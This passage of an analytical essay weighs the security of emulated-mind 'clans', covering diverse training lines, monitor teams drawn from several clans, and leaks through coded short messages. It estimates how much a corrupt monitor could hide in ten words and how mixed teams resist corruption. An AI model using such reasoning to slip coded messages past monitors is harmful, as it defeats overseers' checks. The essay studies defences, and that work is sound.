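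Lines also make rollback more useful. *System on Chip Rejuvenation in the Wake of Persistent Attacks* (2023) describes Samsara, a framework that relaunches parts of a reconfigurable chip from templates that do the same job with different internal designs. If an Anna from the third line falls for a trick, the clan could likewise replace her with an Anna from the seventh. On the figures above, the chance that the same trick works again drops from 80 to 20 per cent. The replacement may take a while to learn the job.

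### The price of ten trainings

The share of a clan's output needed to train ten lines depends largely on the clan's size. If training a template uses 1,000 units of output, and each worker made from it produces 100 units over her working life, one training uses 1 per cent of the output of a clan of 1,000. Ten trainings use 10 per cent, but in a clan of a million they use only 0.01 per cent. A large clan could therefore support many lines, and it also has more to lose from a weakness that all its members share.

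The clan may not need ten complete trainings. Hanson expects employers to want trainees whose productivity varies widely, so that they can copy the best. If the clan trained thousands of copies, as Shulman suggests, and kept ten good ones, it could start ten lines from them. However, variants trained together might share more weaknesses than lines that had developed separately.

Trust between lines would be harder to justify. An Anna can still predict members of her own line by introspection, but in a clan of ten equal lines, about nine out of ten of her colleagues belong to other lines. A warning that works for one line may not work for the others, so the clan also loses some of the advantage of repairing a flaw once for everybody.

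Identity checks also become less reliable. Annas from two lines can question each other only about what happened before the lines separated, and a copy stolen from any line has those memories. They have less reason to expect each other to share jokes and habits of thought, so they may mistake a stranger's odd remark for the manner of another line. If the clan looks for corruption by comparing copies that have had similar lives, it now has at most 100 copies for each comparison instead of 1,000.

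It would be cheaper to keep one template and vary the copies automatically. Birman and Schneider (2009), in *The Monoculture Risk Put into Context*, argue that the usual view of software monocultures is too simple, and that a monoculture combined with automated diversity is a very sensible defence once one considers how attackers react. The direct equivalent is scrambling the memory layout of the emulation program, but that wouldn't protect the copies from persuasion. To vary the minds themselves, an operator might start copies in different moods, change the order of their lessons or give them different combinations of mental tweaks. Hanson imagines a stage when a thousand useful tweaks exist. Nobody knows whether any of them would make a mind respond differently to a threat or a bribe, and small variations seem unlikely to change a deep fear.

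### Diversity that pays for itself

Hanson objects that a single-version clan would innovate less, which gives clans a reason to have several lines even if they face no attackers. In his Overcoming Bias post, he adds that the copy with the best average across all tasks may be much worse at each task than the best copy for that task.

If a specialist produces 115 units where the all-round template produces 100, her extra 15 units more than cover the additional 9 units per worker that ten trainings require in the clan of 1,000. The clan would have chosen to have lines anyway, so it gives up no output for any security they bring.

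Shulman has a partial answer, because his superorganism innovates through its training experiments. But these experiments improve one version at a time and keep only what fits into a single mind. Hanson's objection seems strong for a clan that does many kinds of work, but weak for one that sells a single service. Hanson also thinks innovation would matter less to growth in an emulation economy than it does in ours, though it would still matter greatly.

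Specialisation and security require different ways of dividing the lines among departments. The clan is most productive if it draws all 100 accountants from the accounting line, but a lever that works on 80 per cent of that line then captures 80 of the 100 people who handle the money. If the clan instead staffed every department with ten members from each line, the lever would reach about 26 accountants, but most of the accountants would not be specialists. Training two accounting lines of 50 would be a compromise, because the lever would reach about 50 accountants and all 100 would be trained for the work.

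### Teams drawn from several clans

All copies of Anna remember the same childhood, however long they have lived apart, but copies of John don't share those memories. Shulman's treaty monitors use this difference. Each member of the ruling coalition contributes copies to a joint team that looks for violations everywhere, including in the coalition members' own territory. The monitors run inside an open-source program that protects them from tampering. They inspect incoming sensory data together, and each has an independent way to alert the world.

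An attacker who wants to silence a team of monitors from different clans has to corrupt every member. If four monitors come from four clans and each has an independent 10 per cent chance of being corrupt, the chance that all four would ignore a violation is one in 10,000. If all four come from one clan, the same method might corrupt them all, so the chance could be close to 10 per cent. Mixed teams should also reduce the nepotism that Hanson worries about, because a John who audits an Anna has less reason to protect her.

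They are worse at keeping secrets. If any one of the four can reveal what the team has seen, one corrupt member is enough for a leak, and the chance of having at least one is about 34 per cent. Shulman limits the danger by reverting the monitors to saved states and by allowing only short, public messages, so that nobody can hide a code in them. The messages would have to be very short, because ten words chosen from a vocabulary of 1,000 can carry about 100 bits, which is most of a 128-bit key. A fixed list of a few permitted alarms would be safer.

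One corrupt monitor can also raise false alarms, and if she does so often enough, people may stop listening to the honest monitors. Variety among the monitors also doesn't protect the program they all run in, and a flaw there could expose every clan's monitors at once.

Using mixed teams for everyday work would reduce a clan's privacy. A John who sits beside an Anna for ten years learns what frightens her, and his clan can use that in the next negotiation. Clans might still mix, though. Hanson expects work teams to combine people of similar ages with different thinking styles, and he suggests that having only one member of each clan in a social setting keeps relations simple. Where operators copy and retire whole teams together, he expects the members to socialise mostly among themselves. After a few years, the John and the Anna might be more loyal to each other than to their clans. This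 would weaken the check that each is supposed to provide and give Shulman's monitors another reason to revert regularly.

### A clan and an ordinary organisation

None of this shows that a clan would be less secure than a company or a government department, whose staff also betray it. As a rough comparison, suppose the same attacker approaches 1,000 unrelated people. He can't rehearse on them, and 5 per cent give way, so he gains 50. Against an undivided clan, he gains 800 members if he steals a copy and finds a lever, and none otherwise. The clan loses fewer members on average if his chance of doing both is below 6.25 per cent.

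The number of traitors the attacker needs matters more than the averages. If one is enough, he is almost certain to find one among the 1,000 unrelated people. In 2013 a single contractor, Edward Snowden, gave journalists a vast number of secret documents from the US National Security Agency. A clan whose template reliably refuses every approach except the unknown lever would contain no traitor unless the attacker found that lever. But the template has to be extraordinarily reliable, because if each Anna had even a 0.1 per cent chance of giving way for some accidental reason, a clan of 1,000 would more likely than not contain a traitor.

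If the attacker needs a majority, the unrelated people are much safer. Fifty traitors can't outvote 950 colleagues, but whatever sways one copy could sway the whole clan. So a clan looks well suited to guarding something that any one guard could steal, provided thieves rarely capture its copies, but badly suited to running an election, a central bank or an army on its own.

Secrets are also easier to keep among unrelated people. In an ordinary organisation, only those who have been told a secret can reveal it, and new members don't start out knowing the director's passwords. A clan comes close to this only if it gives every copy her own keys and protects nothing with memories from before the branch point.

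An organisation of unrelated emulations would fall somewhere in between. An attacker could steal and study them too, but he would learn mainly about one person from each theft. To turn 501 of 1,000 with levers that work 80 per cent of the time, he would have to steal and study about 626 of them, whereas one Anna might be enough for the clan. This protection would be much weaker in the insecure world that Eckersley and Sandberg fear, where a thief might take all 1,000 saved states through one flaw in the emulation program and have plenty of stolen computer time to study them.

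Biological humans would keep their advantage even there, because nobody can restart them. A clan could ask some of them to approve its largest decisions, but even a quick approval could mean weeks of waiting at the clan's speed.
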